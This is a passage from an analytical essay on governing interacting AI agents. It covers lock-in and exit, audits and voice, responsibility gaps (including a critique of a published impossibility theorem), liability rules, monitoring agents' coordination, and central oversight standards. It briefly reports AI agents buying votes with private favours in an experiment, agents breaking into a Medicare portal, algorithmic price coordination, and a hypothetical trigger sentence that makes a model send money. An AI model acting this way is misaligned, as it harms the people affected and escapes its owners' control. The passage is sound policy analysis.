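Lock-in enters the model in two ways. It can lengthen L, as when a hotel has to see out a two-year contract or spend months moving its systems while the bad treatment continues. It can also lower α, because a hotel that notices the bad treatment may stay to avoid the cost of moving. The formula gives these limits on the size of an accountable group:

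| Rounds before a member can leave (L) | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A group needs at least three members to be worth joining, so with a limit of two, no worthwhile group is accountable through exit. If only α is halved or only L is quadrupled, some groups can still be both worthwhile and accountable through exit, but none can if both changes are made.

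Agent platforms can make it hard for members to leave, even when they share a protocol with other platforms. Xie lists what a developer builds up on a platform: workflows, connections to tools, permission settings, test results, records of completed tasks, and memory that users have authorised. Once the developer has invested in these, the platform can raise its fees, send the agent less work or favour an agent of its own. MCP and A2A would let a rival marketplace read messages from a guesthouse's booking agent, for example, but they would not transfer the agent's reputation or a user's consent to move stored memory. They also offer no evidence that a new version of an agent still does what the old one did.

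Individual users have a similar problem. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an assistant's accumulated memory makes switching hard, because the user has to teach a new one everything again. In the trip example, the assistant may know that the traveller has a bad knee and dislikes early flights. The paper proposes, as a proposition to test, that portability rights and common standards would make switching easier.

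AI may weaken some forms of lock-in by doing the work of moving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will handle the whole migration, including matching data formats and testing connections. The remaining barrier it identifies is coordination, because a member that moves cannot make its trading partners move too. For example, a hotel could transfer its records in an afternoon, but its guests might still be using the old system.

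Xie proposes a right of exit, which would let a developer take an authorised and verifiable part of its records to another platform. Unlike a promise to freeze fees, this right lets the platform change its terms when costs rise or a tool becomes unsafe. A platform might offer the right voluntarily, because developers invest more when they can keep some of the return. In Xie's numerical illustration, each developer's investment rises from 0.2 to 0.7 units as portability goes from none to complete.

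Portability also has drawbacks. Rivals can benefit from work they did not support, and records may be forged, contain other people's data or describe a model that has since changed. A second platform also has to accept the records. If each platform waits for the other to pay for the first step, neither acts, even when both would gain. Xie's results are theoretical, so they identify the trade-offs but not how a real platform should balance them.

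### Accountability without individual exit

The limit of seven applies when members can only threaten to leave individually. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that collective exit, audits, legal sanctions and reputation could sustain accountability in larger groups. In their example, if all the delegates left for good as soon as the centre exploited one of them, the centre would have to bear the whole cost alone. It would still not benefit from exploiting everybody before they left in any group of up to 48. One centre could then govern all 30 agents accountably, instead of the minimum of five otherwise needed. The agents in the simulations could not organise a collective exit because they could not tell one another what had happened to them.

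A fine can also deter the centre from exploiting its members. In the group of 30, the centre gains 1.96 from exploitation and loses 0.11 through the threat of exit, so the expected penalty has to make up the remaining 1.85. An auditor who caught half of all cases could achieve that with a fine of about 4 per exploited delegate. This matters most for regulators, because the threat of exit was never likely to keep them honest. That role belongs to courts and elections, which the model leaves out.

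In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) examine audits in a separate model of an AI vendor and a business customer. The vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is less useful to a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave, so a locked-in customer monitors less, and the vendor then spends less on prevention. The vendor still produces whatever documents the customer requires at purchase, so its paperwork can look complete throughout.

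In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, which uses illustrative figures, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, it is 0.37. Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 on the model's scale reduces it to 0.27. A strong enough independent audit reduces it to zero at any level of lock-in, because the audit produces evidence without help from the vendor or the customer. They also warn that auditors and the firms they audit may share an interest in merely looking rigorous, and an audit of that kind adds little.

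Members can also complain. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who identified two basic responses to an organisation in decline: leaving ("exit") and pressing for change from within ("voice"). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes a case of voice, the protests against OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model. Many users relied on ChatGPT for work or study, and some felt that their companion could not exist on another company's service. Since they saw no real way to leave, they collectively pressed OpenAI to reverse its decision.

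The evidence on voice among AI agents is mixed. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a game in which an elected manager could fine or reward the others. Groups built on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only four of 48. Challengers split the opposing vote, so the incumbent won with the largest share. The low turnover suggests weak accountability, though the mixed groups were already cooperating almost all the time and may have had little reason to want a change. More worryingly, when the manager's job carried a salary, five of the six models offered private favours in exchange for votes. Agents had no option to leave, and each condition ran only five times.

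*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Agents harvested a shared resource under leaders instructed to be anything from altruistic to competitive. Groups that elected their leaders earned 16.7 per cent more than groups with fixed ones, and their resource lasted 35.5 per cent longer. The advantage was larger with 20 agents than with eight, so voice, unlike exit in the delegation model, did not weaken as groups grew, at least over that small range. Much of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding bad leaders. In the groups of 20, a permanent leader instructed to favour the group did better on average than elected ones.

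Reputation looks less promising. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting agents to cooperate in games where each could gain by letting the others down. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), agents scored 0.07 without any mechanism. Showing them their partners' past behaviour raised this to 0.32, but adding the history of those partners' partners gave only 0.23. A trusted mediator that could act for the players reached 0.70, and contracts with payments attached reached 0.80. These were games between equals, so the scores may not carry over to a centre and its members. The two best mechanisms also relied on the experiment's software to carry out the mediator's plan and make the payments, whereas a hotel would need a court to enforce a contract against its marketplace.

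## Whether responsibility can be pinned on one party

A court has to decide who was responsible for the harm before it can fine a marketplace or order an agent's owner to pay. When the traveller arrived a day late and found the room gone, any of three agents might have been at fault, and an investigator would need complete logs to work out which. Some critics go further and argue that when people and agents produce an outcome jointly, there may be no responsible party, however good the records are.

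### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility fairly. He observed that people normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it has a flaw. Both judgments depend on control. An operator can decide how to use a machine because the manual describes what it will do, but that control weakens if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.

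Matthias accepted that blameless accidents are nothing new. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. But he worried that learning machines would make such cases common enough to threaten the basis of liability law. An agent built on a language model raises the same worry even if it doesn't learn while in use, because its owner cannot predict how it will respond to every message from a stranger's agent.

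*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) argues that careless people can be blamed for the harm a machine causes even if its behaviour was unpredictable. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks is to blame if it injures somebody, even though she could not have foreseen exactly what it would do. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everybody took proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify the cases. If these cases exist, they do little to weaken the incentive to take care, because careless owners still face blame, damages and punishment. Königs adds that it may be just to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame for it.

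Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, arguing that either nobody is to blame for a harm or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues against Königs that a gap nobody needs to worry about is a contradiction in terms. The disagreement is partly about words, but victims can lose several things when nobody is responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions compensation, apologies and explanations, and insurance provides only compensation.

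Königs sets aside the many-hands problem, though he expects some of his findings to apply to it. His test works well if one of the firms in the trip was careless. It helps less if each firm took reasonable care over its own agent and the mistake came from how the agents' messages combined. The traveller then has nobody to blame, and can recover the money only under a rule that does not require fault.

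### Four axioms and a threshold

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga, in *The Accountability Horizon*, tried to replace this debate with a proof. Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that affect one another. A scheme for such a group divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and they require it to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only parties that causally contributed to the outcome can have a share.
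- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the party did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party has a share above some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 100 per cent.

They also measure each agent's autonomy in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's, and executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside what the supervisor would approve. Evaluative autonomy is how far its goals differ from the supervisor's, and social autonomy is roughly the share of its communications that it starts itself. Only epistemic and executive autonomy matter for the theorem, and their product is called compound autonomy. An agent with an epistemic autonomy of 0.8 and an executive autonomy of 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

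The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one agent in it. The agent's output influences the person, and the person's response comes back to influence the agent, perhaps through others. The threshold is:

threshold = 1 − 1 ÷ |C|

Here |C| is the number of participants, human and artificial, in the smallest such loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. According to the theorem, no scheme can satisfy all four axioms if every agent in the group's mixed loops has a compound autonomy above the threshold.

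The proof has three steps. First, some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop, so under Attributability only its members can have a share. Second, no member can fully predict the others. If Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the agents, the proof holds that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, and the foreseeability bound limits each share to the same figure. Third, the shares must add up to 1, which is possible only if:

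|C| × (1 − Λ) ≥ 1

Rearranging this gives the threshold. Non-vacuity plays no part unless the minimum share is large.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through a clinic and a trading firm, with invented autonomy scores. The clinic's loop consists of a diagnostic agent, a treatment agent and a physician who reviews their recommendations. The diagnostic agent has a compound autonomy of 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255, and the treatment agent has 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, so Λ is 0.175. The smallest loop at the trading firm also has three members. They consider the firm twice, the second time with more autonomous agents:

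| | Clinic | Trading firm | Trading firm, more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest compound autonomy (Λ) | 0.175 | 0.621 | 0.700 |
| Threshold | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Most that one member can bear | 82.5% | 37.9% | 30% |
| Most that all three can bear | 247.5% | 113.7% | 90% |
| Share nobody can bear | none | none | 10% |

The clinic passes easily, but only if software bears part of the responsibility. The physician can bear at most 82.5 per cent, so the two agents must bear at least 17.5 per cent between them, and neither can pay damages or give a patient's family a legally meaningful explanation. If responsibility could be assigned only to people, a loop with one person in it would fail as soon as Λ rose above zero.

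The effect of adding participants is also odd. With Λ at 0.700, a loop of four could bear 120 per cent, so a fourth contributor would solve the trading firm's problem. In the many-hands problem, by contrast, each extra contributor makes responsibility harder to assign. (Tibebu and Shemtaga write at one point that a smaller loop leaves fewer systems above the threshold. Their formula implies the opposite.)

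### An error in the second step

The second step of the proof appears to be wrong. Suppose a booking can end in only two ways, with the hotel honouring it or not, and both depend only on the loop. If Λ is 0.700, the proof limits every member to a probability of at most 30 per cent for each result. But one of the two must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, and under this limit they add up to at most 60 per cent.

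The paper's mistake is to assume that someone who cannot predict an outcome gives it a low probability. A person who cannot see a coin toss still gives heads a 50 per cent chance. An intermediate formula in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final bound leaves it out. If the hotel honours 95 per cent of bookings, each member can foresee with high probability that a booking will be honoured, however autonomous the agents are.

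The companion claim, that a satisfactory scheme always exists below the threshold, has a different weakness. It needs a lower limit on how well the members can foresee the outcome, but the proof sets an upper limit for each member. If three people each gave a mishap a 1 per cent chance, the foreseeability bound would let them bear only 3 per cent of the responsibility between them, whether or not any agent was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. They base this assumption on a legal test of causation, but that test concerns what caused a harm, so it doesn't show that anybody could have expected it.

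The foreseeability bound and Completeness conflict even in ordinary accidents. If two drivers collide and each had a one in ten thousand chance of a crash on that journey, together they could bear at most 0.02 per cent of the responsibility. No court reasons this way. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace the bound partly to proportional liability, under which damages depend on the probability that the defendant caused the harm. A court judges that probability after the event, and it can be close to 100 per cent for a crash that was very unlikely beforehand.

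The theorem therefore does not prove that autonomy makes it impossible to assign responsibility. It does show a tension, similar to the one Matthias described, between never holding people responsible for more than they could foresee and always having someone to hold responsible.

### The synthetic collectives

The simulations cannot resolve the problems with the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 groups, each with five people and five agents. They randomly assigned the autonomy scores and the links between members, with 1,000 groups at each of three link densities. Every group above the threshold had some responsibility that nobody could bear, and no group below it did.

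This result was certain in advance, because the simulation calculated the unassigned share as 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ |C|. The simulation therefore checks that the code follows the formula. A second experiment varied the weights of the four kinds of autonomy in a summary index. This never moved a group across the threshold, as expected, since the weights do not appear in the threshold.

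A third experiment gives a little more evidence of how often the theorem would apply if it were true. It used smaller groups of three people and two highly autonomous agents, with average epistemic and executive scores of about 0.83. Only 6.9 per cent of groups were past the point of impossibility when the non-vacuity axiom required somebody to bear at least 1 per cent of the responsibility, and 27.2 per cent were past it when the minimum was half.

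Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the experiments test the model's internal consistency and do not show that it fits real systems. They think researchers could estimate the autonomy scores from logs of approvals, predictions and messages, and call this the most productive next step. Until somebody does, nobody can say where a real marketplace or trading firm would fall.

### Who administers the shares

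Even a sound version of the theorem would not count against centralised governance in particular. Tibebu and Shemtaga write that centralised governance must fail above the threshold and that, on Elinor Ostrom's evidence, polycentric arrangements can then succeed. But their model contains only people, agents, the links between them and a rule for dividing responsibility, with nothing to represent a governor. Five marketplaces that each divided responsibility among individuals would have to meet the same four axioms as a single regulator.

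Changing who can hold responsibility would make a difference. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning some of it to coalitions, and leave the details to a later paper. They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A national court could hold a group responsible at least as easily as several marketplaces could, and it would have better means of making the group pay.

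Tibebu and Shemtaga also state that more transparency and auditing cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But epistemic autonomy falls by definition when a supervisor learns more about what an agent believes. In the earlier example, if disclosure reduced the agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7, its compound autonomy would fall from 0.72 to 0.63, which is below the threshold for a loop of three. The agent would still have permission to do everything it did before. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this effect but classify it as a reduction in autonomy. On their model, an authority with the power to demand disclosure could therefore be useful.

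### Liability without foresight

The law has long had ways to make somebody pay for harm that nobody foresaw. Under strict liability, an agent's owner would pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner had not been careless. This rule gives up the foreseeability bound but keeps Attributability in the ordinary legal sense, because the traveller would still have to show that the owner's agent contributed to the loss.

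The theorem's version of Attributability is stricter. It assigns no share of a loop's outcome to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that outsiders have no causal effect on it. That would exclude the company that deployed the hotel's agent, wrote its instructions and could have switched it off, unless the company also took part in the exchange. Most people would regard those decisions as causes of what the agent did. An owner is also the party most likely to have insurance.

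Joint and several liability applies when several parties cause one indivisible loss. Suppose a replacement room costs the traveller $300, and the assistant's maker, the airline and the hotel are all liable. The traveller can demand the full $300 from any one of them but cannot collect more than $300 in total. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the other two. The traveller does not need to know how to divide the blame among the three, which helps when each firm's logs cover only its own systems.

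This rule drops the foreseeability bound too. It also departs from Completeness at first, because three parties are each liable for 100 per cent. The shares total 100 per cent again once the firms settle with one another.

Whether giving up the foreseeability bound is a drawback depends on what responsibility is for. Condemning a hotelier for something nobody could have expected would be unfair, but making the hotelier's insurer pay for a room is much easier to justify, since the hotel chose to use the agent and profits from it. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018) argues that fallible people acting in an uncertain world can still owe repair for the harm they cause. Societies should choose practices that encourage innovation without leaving the victims of its side effects to cope alone.

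Under these rules, a guesthouse that contributed very little to the problem could end up paying for everything if the assistant's maker goes bankrupt and the airline is out of reach abroad. Owners who fear this may keep useful agents switched off. Paying the traveller also does not establish what went wrong or how the firms can prevent it next time.

Liability also works only through people and companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law and economics of principals and their agents to AI. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility as well as liability. Liability gives owners a reason to build some of that infrastructure.

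### Watching the interactions

Coordination transparency, which Bohr proposed in the journal *AI & Society* in January 2026, would focus on making agents' interactions visible. It responds to systems whose controls reassure people even though they can't effectively control how the agents coordinate. Its four components are interaction logging, live monitoring of coordination, intervention hooks and boundary conditions. In a town where hotels let agents set their prices, this could mean logging the agents' exchanges, raising an alert when all the prices rise together, being able to pause automatic pricing, and setting a limit in advance on how fast prices can rise.

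OwnYourAI, a vendor that has published a summary of the proposal, describes such a case, in which petrol stations used pricing software. The software affected the market only once all the local stations had adopted it, which suggests that the algorithms coordinated without any agreement between the owners. An auditor who checked each station's pricing decisions separately would have missed the effect.

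The case supports monitoring interactions, but it is a poor example of an outcome that nobody caused. If the effect required every station to use the software, any owner could have prevented it by declining, so each owner's choice was a necessary cause. The owners may not have known what their combined choices would do, and monitoring could supply that knowledge. An owner who kept the software running after an alert would have a much weaker claim to be blameless.

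Monitoring interactions between agents does not determine who should be liable for harm. It is also difficult, because a large population has too many possible pairs to check and a harmful pattern may involve more than two agents. OwnYourAI notes that regulators often have limited technical expertise in multi-agent systems and would need to build considerable capacity. It is also unclear what builders should make visible. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 early adopters who both build and use such systems, describes transparency in them as still under-defined.

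The proposal's supporters present it as an alternative to restoring centralised human control, but somebody has to receive logs from every hotel in the town to see that the prices moved together. This could be a shared body set up by the hotels, a marketplace or a regulator. In each case, information about the whole market would be held in one place, even if the power to act on it remained dispersed.

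### One answerable party

A simpler approach is to decide in advance who answers for an outcome. The victim then knows whom to approach, and the named party has a reason to choose its partners carefully, keep records and write contracts that let it recover money from whoever was at fault. For instance, if the assistant's maker had to answer for the whole trip, it would probably stop dealing with airlines that refused to share their logs.

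There is some mathematical support for this view. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao count a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. Suppose that the assistant can request a room or not, and that the hotel's agent can accept or refuse a request:

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed otherwise |
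|---|---|
| The assistant asks and the hotel accepts | Both, since either could have prevented the booking |
| The assistant asks and the hotel refuses | The hotel only |
| The assistant never asks | Nobody, since the hotel might have refused |

Even this small transaction contains both a responsibility gap and an outcome for which two parties are responsible. If the hotel had to accept every request for a listed room, the assistant alone would decide the outcome and be the only party responsible for it, whichever outcome occurred.

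Naumov and Tao prove that this holds generally for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Every possible outcome has a responsible party if and only if the procedure is what they call an elected dictatorship, in which, however events unfold, there is a point at which one party could settle the decision either way. Which party this is can depend on the circumstances. Their companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), shows that when parties act in turn, a procedure that never makes two of them responsible for the same outcome must also be an elected dictatorship. If there are only two parties, one of them must have the power to settle the decision either way from the start.

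Jiang (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, cites a similar earlier result by Braham and van Hees. They found that, in another kind of group decision, a procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmentation must be a dictatorship.

In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. No committee member can determine the result alone, so none is individually responsible for it. The dean is responsible however the committee votes, because the dean could have decided either way at the start. Similarly, a hotelier who could have made a decision personally would remain responsible after handing it to a group of agents.

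These results define responsibility entirely by power over the outcome, so they leave out carelessness and intention. They also become more complicated when parties cannot see what others have done, as is normal between firms. The "dictator" controls one decision, so no single body needs to rule the whole ecosystem. A marketplace could require one named firm to have the final say on each booking, and thousands of different firms could fill that role.

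Naming a responsible party in advance can be a formality. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that a group can always designate one human overseer, but that this breaks the link between responsibility and causation if the overseer has no effect on events. A night clerk who has to sign off ten thousand bookings would be such an overseer. Kiener (2022) examines whether people might bridge a responsibility gap at will. If the clerk willingly accepted responsibility, a traveller would have someone to complain to, but this would do nothing to prevent the next mistake. The named party should therefore be able to refuse, limit or stop the agents' actions, and have enough money or insurance to pay compensation. This is usually the company that deploys the agents.

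OpenAI owned the agents in both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, so finding a company to hold responsible didn't require a theory of shared responsibility. The difficulty was noticing what the agents had done. The trip example is harder because it involves four firms, but each agent still has an owner that a contract or statute could name.

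## The case for central oversight: consistent standards

Contracts and statutes can specify which company is responsible for an agent, but they may not all specify the same one. Suppose the traveller's assistant could have booked the same room through any of five marketplaces. Two hold the assistant's maker responsible for a wrong date, two hold the hotel responsible, and the fifth has no rule. The traveller never chose between these rules, because the assistant picked a marketplace in a fraction of a second. Defenders of central oversight would apply a single rule to all five marketplaces.

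### One rule for the same conduct

Suppose an airline's agent claims that one seat is left when there are forty. One marketplace might expel the agent, while another might treat the claim as ordinary sales talk, even though the traveller overpays by the same amount in both. A single rule would treat the two cases alike, which most people regard as part of fairness, and developers would know in advance what their agents must not do. A single rule would also be simpler to agree on. Twenty marketplaces would need 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2) to recognise one another's rules in pairs, but only 20 decisions to adopt a common standard.

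Separate rules also let firms seek out the most lenient authority. If one marketplace verifies who owns each agent and another does not, sellers who dislike the cost or the scrutiny will list with the second. The stricter marketplace loses commission on their sales and comes under pressure to relax its checks. It cannot solve this problem alone, because the sellers it turns away continue to sell elsewhere. A minimum standard that applied everywhere would remove this incentive to switch marketplaces.

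### Records that others can compare

An agent expelled from one marketplace for false bookings can register at another under a new name. If both marketplaces identified agents and their owners in the same way, the second could look up the expulsion.

Incident reports in a common format could also reveal problems that are too small to notice locally. Suppose ten marketplaces each see an average of two wrongly issued refunds a month, and a flaw in a widely used model then adds one more at each. A marketplace that counts three has little reason for alarm, because chance alone would produce three or more in about a third of ordinary months. Together, the ten count 30 instead of the usual 20. If ordinary errors at different marketplaces are unrelated, chance would produce a total that high in only about 2 per cent of months. But the counts can't be meaningfully added if one marketplace counts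 refunds, another counts complaints and a third counts only losses above $500.

### Outsiders, emergencies and costs

A marketplace has most reason to please the people who pay its commission. If hotel agents start sending late-night parties to flats in a residential block, the neighbours have no account to close and no vote on the marketplace's terms. A public regulator answers, at least indirectly, to the neighbours as well as the hotels. Similarly, in the Medicare breach, Services Australia had no relationship with the agent that broke into its portal, and a governing body made up of OpenAI and its customers would have had no member with a reason to represent Services Australia's interests.

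Another argument for central oversight is that it could coordinate the response to an emergency. Suppose researchers discover a sentence that makes a popular model send money to whoever types it, and twenty platforms host agents that run on this model. If each platform has an independent 90 per cent chance of suspending those agents within an hour, the chance that all twenty do so is only about 12 per cent, and a thief needs just one that hasn't. Each platform also has a reason to hesitate, because the first to suspend its agents loses business to the rest. An authority with power over all twenty could order them to suspend the agents at the same time.

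A central body can also pay fixed costs once. If a set of tests for agents that handle payments costs $2 million to develop, forty marketplaces that each develop their own will spend $80 million. If they shared one set and each spent $50,000 to connect to it, the total would be $4 million. Small marketplaces would gain most, because many could not afford to develop any tests themselves.

### Evidence from international organisations

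In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, climate and other international agreements to examine whether a single global institution should handle AI policy. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

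On their account, a central body has more political power. The WTO made equal treatment of all its members the basis of world trade, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central authority. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a fix. The protocol did not account for harm to the climate, just as the rules of a hotel marketplace might not account for harm to neighbours.

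However, the WTO example also weakens the claim that a central body takes account of outsiders. The WTO's authority over trade discouraged measures that might have protected the environment. A central body can only be relied on to consider harms within its mandate, and a powerful one may make it harder for others to address harms outside it.

A central body would also be more efficient. Overlapping agreements each have their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend every meeting. Cihon and his co-authors saw the same pattern starting in AI, with several organisations competing for the same few machine-learning experts.

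The main historical evidence against central governance is how long it takes to set up. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the larger number of parties only partly explains the extra time. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

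Central institutions can also fail to adapt or be captured by outside interests. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s, and undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, but having many institutions can also favour the powerful, because small charities, unlike big companies, cannot afford to send someone to every meeting.

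Negotiators also find it hard to combine strict rules with wide participation. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relies on pledges and reviews, with few legal obligations, largely because stricter terms would have needed US Senate approval. The United States joined on these terms but later left.

Forum shopping has good uses as well as bad ones. Developed states moved negotiations over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite the objections of developing states. But campaigners left a slow forum for a new one to obtain a treaty banning landmines. The argument about lax authorities therefore applies when firms move to avoid a rule, but not when others move to obtain a stricter one.

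Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of an institution matters more than whether it is central, and that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own.

Their cases are illustrations, not a systematic sample, and they acknowledge that the WTO's success may simply reflect American support. The parallel with agents is also incomplete, because a state can refuse to sign a treaty but a hotel cannot opt out of national law. The trade-off between strictness and participation is therefore a serious problem for a treaty or voluntary accord, but a much smaller one for a national regulator.

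Since 2020, part of the debate has moved from who should regulate to what they should regulate. The EU now has a single law for 27 countries, and *Regulating AI Agents* criticises that law for treating AI as a product with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks after release. An agent that picks up new tools and deals with strangers every day does not fit this description well. If the criticism is right, a central institution could apply consistent rules and still fail to address the harm.

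### Standard, supervision and control

People who ask for central oversight may mean different powers. A central standard is one text or technical format that everyone is meant to follow. Central supervision means one body checks whether they follow it. Central control means one body can stop or change the agents. Five marketplaces could adopt the same rule about false seat claims while each checks its own sellers and decides when to suspend them. They would have a central standard without central supervision or control.

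The six arguments need different combinations of these powers:

| Argument | Central standard | Central supervision | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for the same conduct | Needed | Useful if local bodies interpret the rule differently | Not needed |
| No shopping for the laxest authority | Needed | Needed unless local enforcement is equally strict | Not needed |
| Comparable records | Needed | Somebody must collect the records, but need not judge them | Not needed |
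| Harms to outsiders | Helps if outsiders have a say in writing it | Useful if members would ignore complaints from outsiders | Not needed |
| A halt in an emergency | Not enough | Useful for finding the problem | Needed |
| Fixed costs paid once | Useful | A shared testing service is enough | Not needed |

Only the argument from emergencies requires central control, and it supports a fairly narrow version. A regulator could have the power to suspend a dangerous model for a few days without any say over ordinary bookings. Even that power is risky, because a mistaken order would simultaneously stop every agent that uses the model, including those rebooking stranded passengers.

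The objections also apply to different kinds of oversight. Hayek's point about local knowledge counts against a detailed central standard, such as a fixed cut-off for late arrivals. The shortage of reviewers limits supervision. Capture is most dangerous where one body has control. Defeating the case for central control is therefore not, by itself, a reason to reject a common incident form.

### The standards now being built

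Four public efforts are under way in Europe, the United States and Britain, and they differ in what they centralise:

| Effort | Legal force | Who checks | Power to halt | Dealings between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | National authorities and the AI Office | Yes | Covered indirectly, through duties on the companies involved |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Nobody, under the initiative itself | No | The main subject |
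| White House Accord | Voluntary | Each company's own team, auditor and board | No | Covered only where a model gets into a system it should not |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Independent experts | Not yet specified | Not mentioned |

The EU has a central standard but divided supervision. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities in each member state handle most of the products that companies build on them. If the traveller's conference is in Lisbon, the airline is French and the hotel's agent comes from a German software company, a wrong booking could involve authorities in three countries as well as the AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that agents blur the division of responsibility between these bodies and may delay intervention. It also finds that the AI Act relies on occasional checks, which leave regulators poorly equipped to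 oversee agents and intervene while they act.

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and codes of practice. The article also argues that these could weaken the limits on agents, because industry helps to draft them and they leave providers discretion.

The American initiative, launched in February 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to addressing interacting agents. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols maintained jointly by developers, and research into agents' security and identity, according to *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards. The identity research could supply the common format that marketplaces need to recognise an expelled agent.

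NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* seeks wide adoption and smooth interoperation, and leaves punishing misconduct to others. Another stated goal is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier." That goal may make it harder to promote the resulting standard abroad as neutral, although developers in many countries already use protocols that began at American companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) concerns the companies that train and deploy the most capable models. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company is to run internal controls during training and deployment, have an internal team check that they work, bring in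 an independent auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, behaviour that closely matches the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies have since agreed with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

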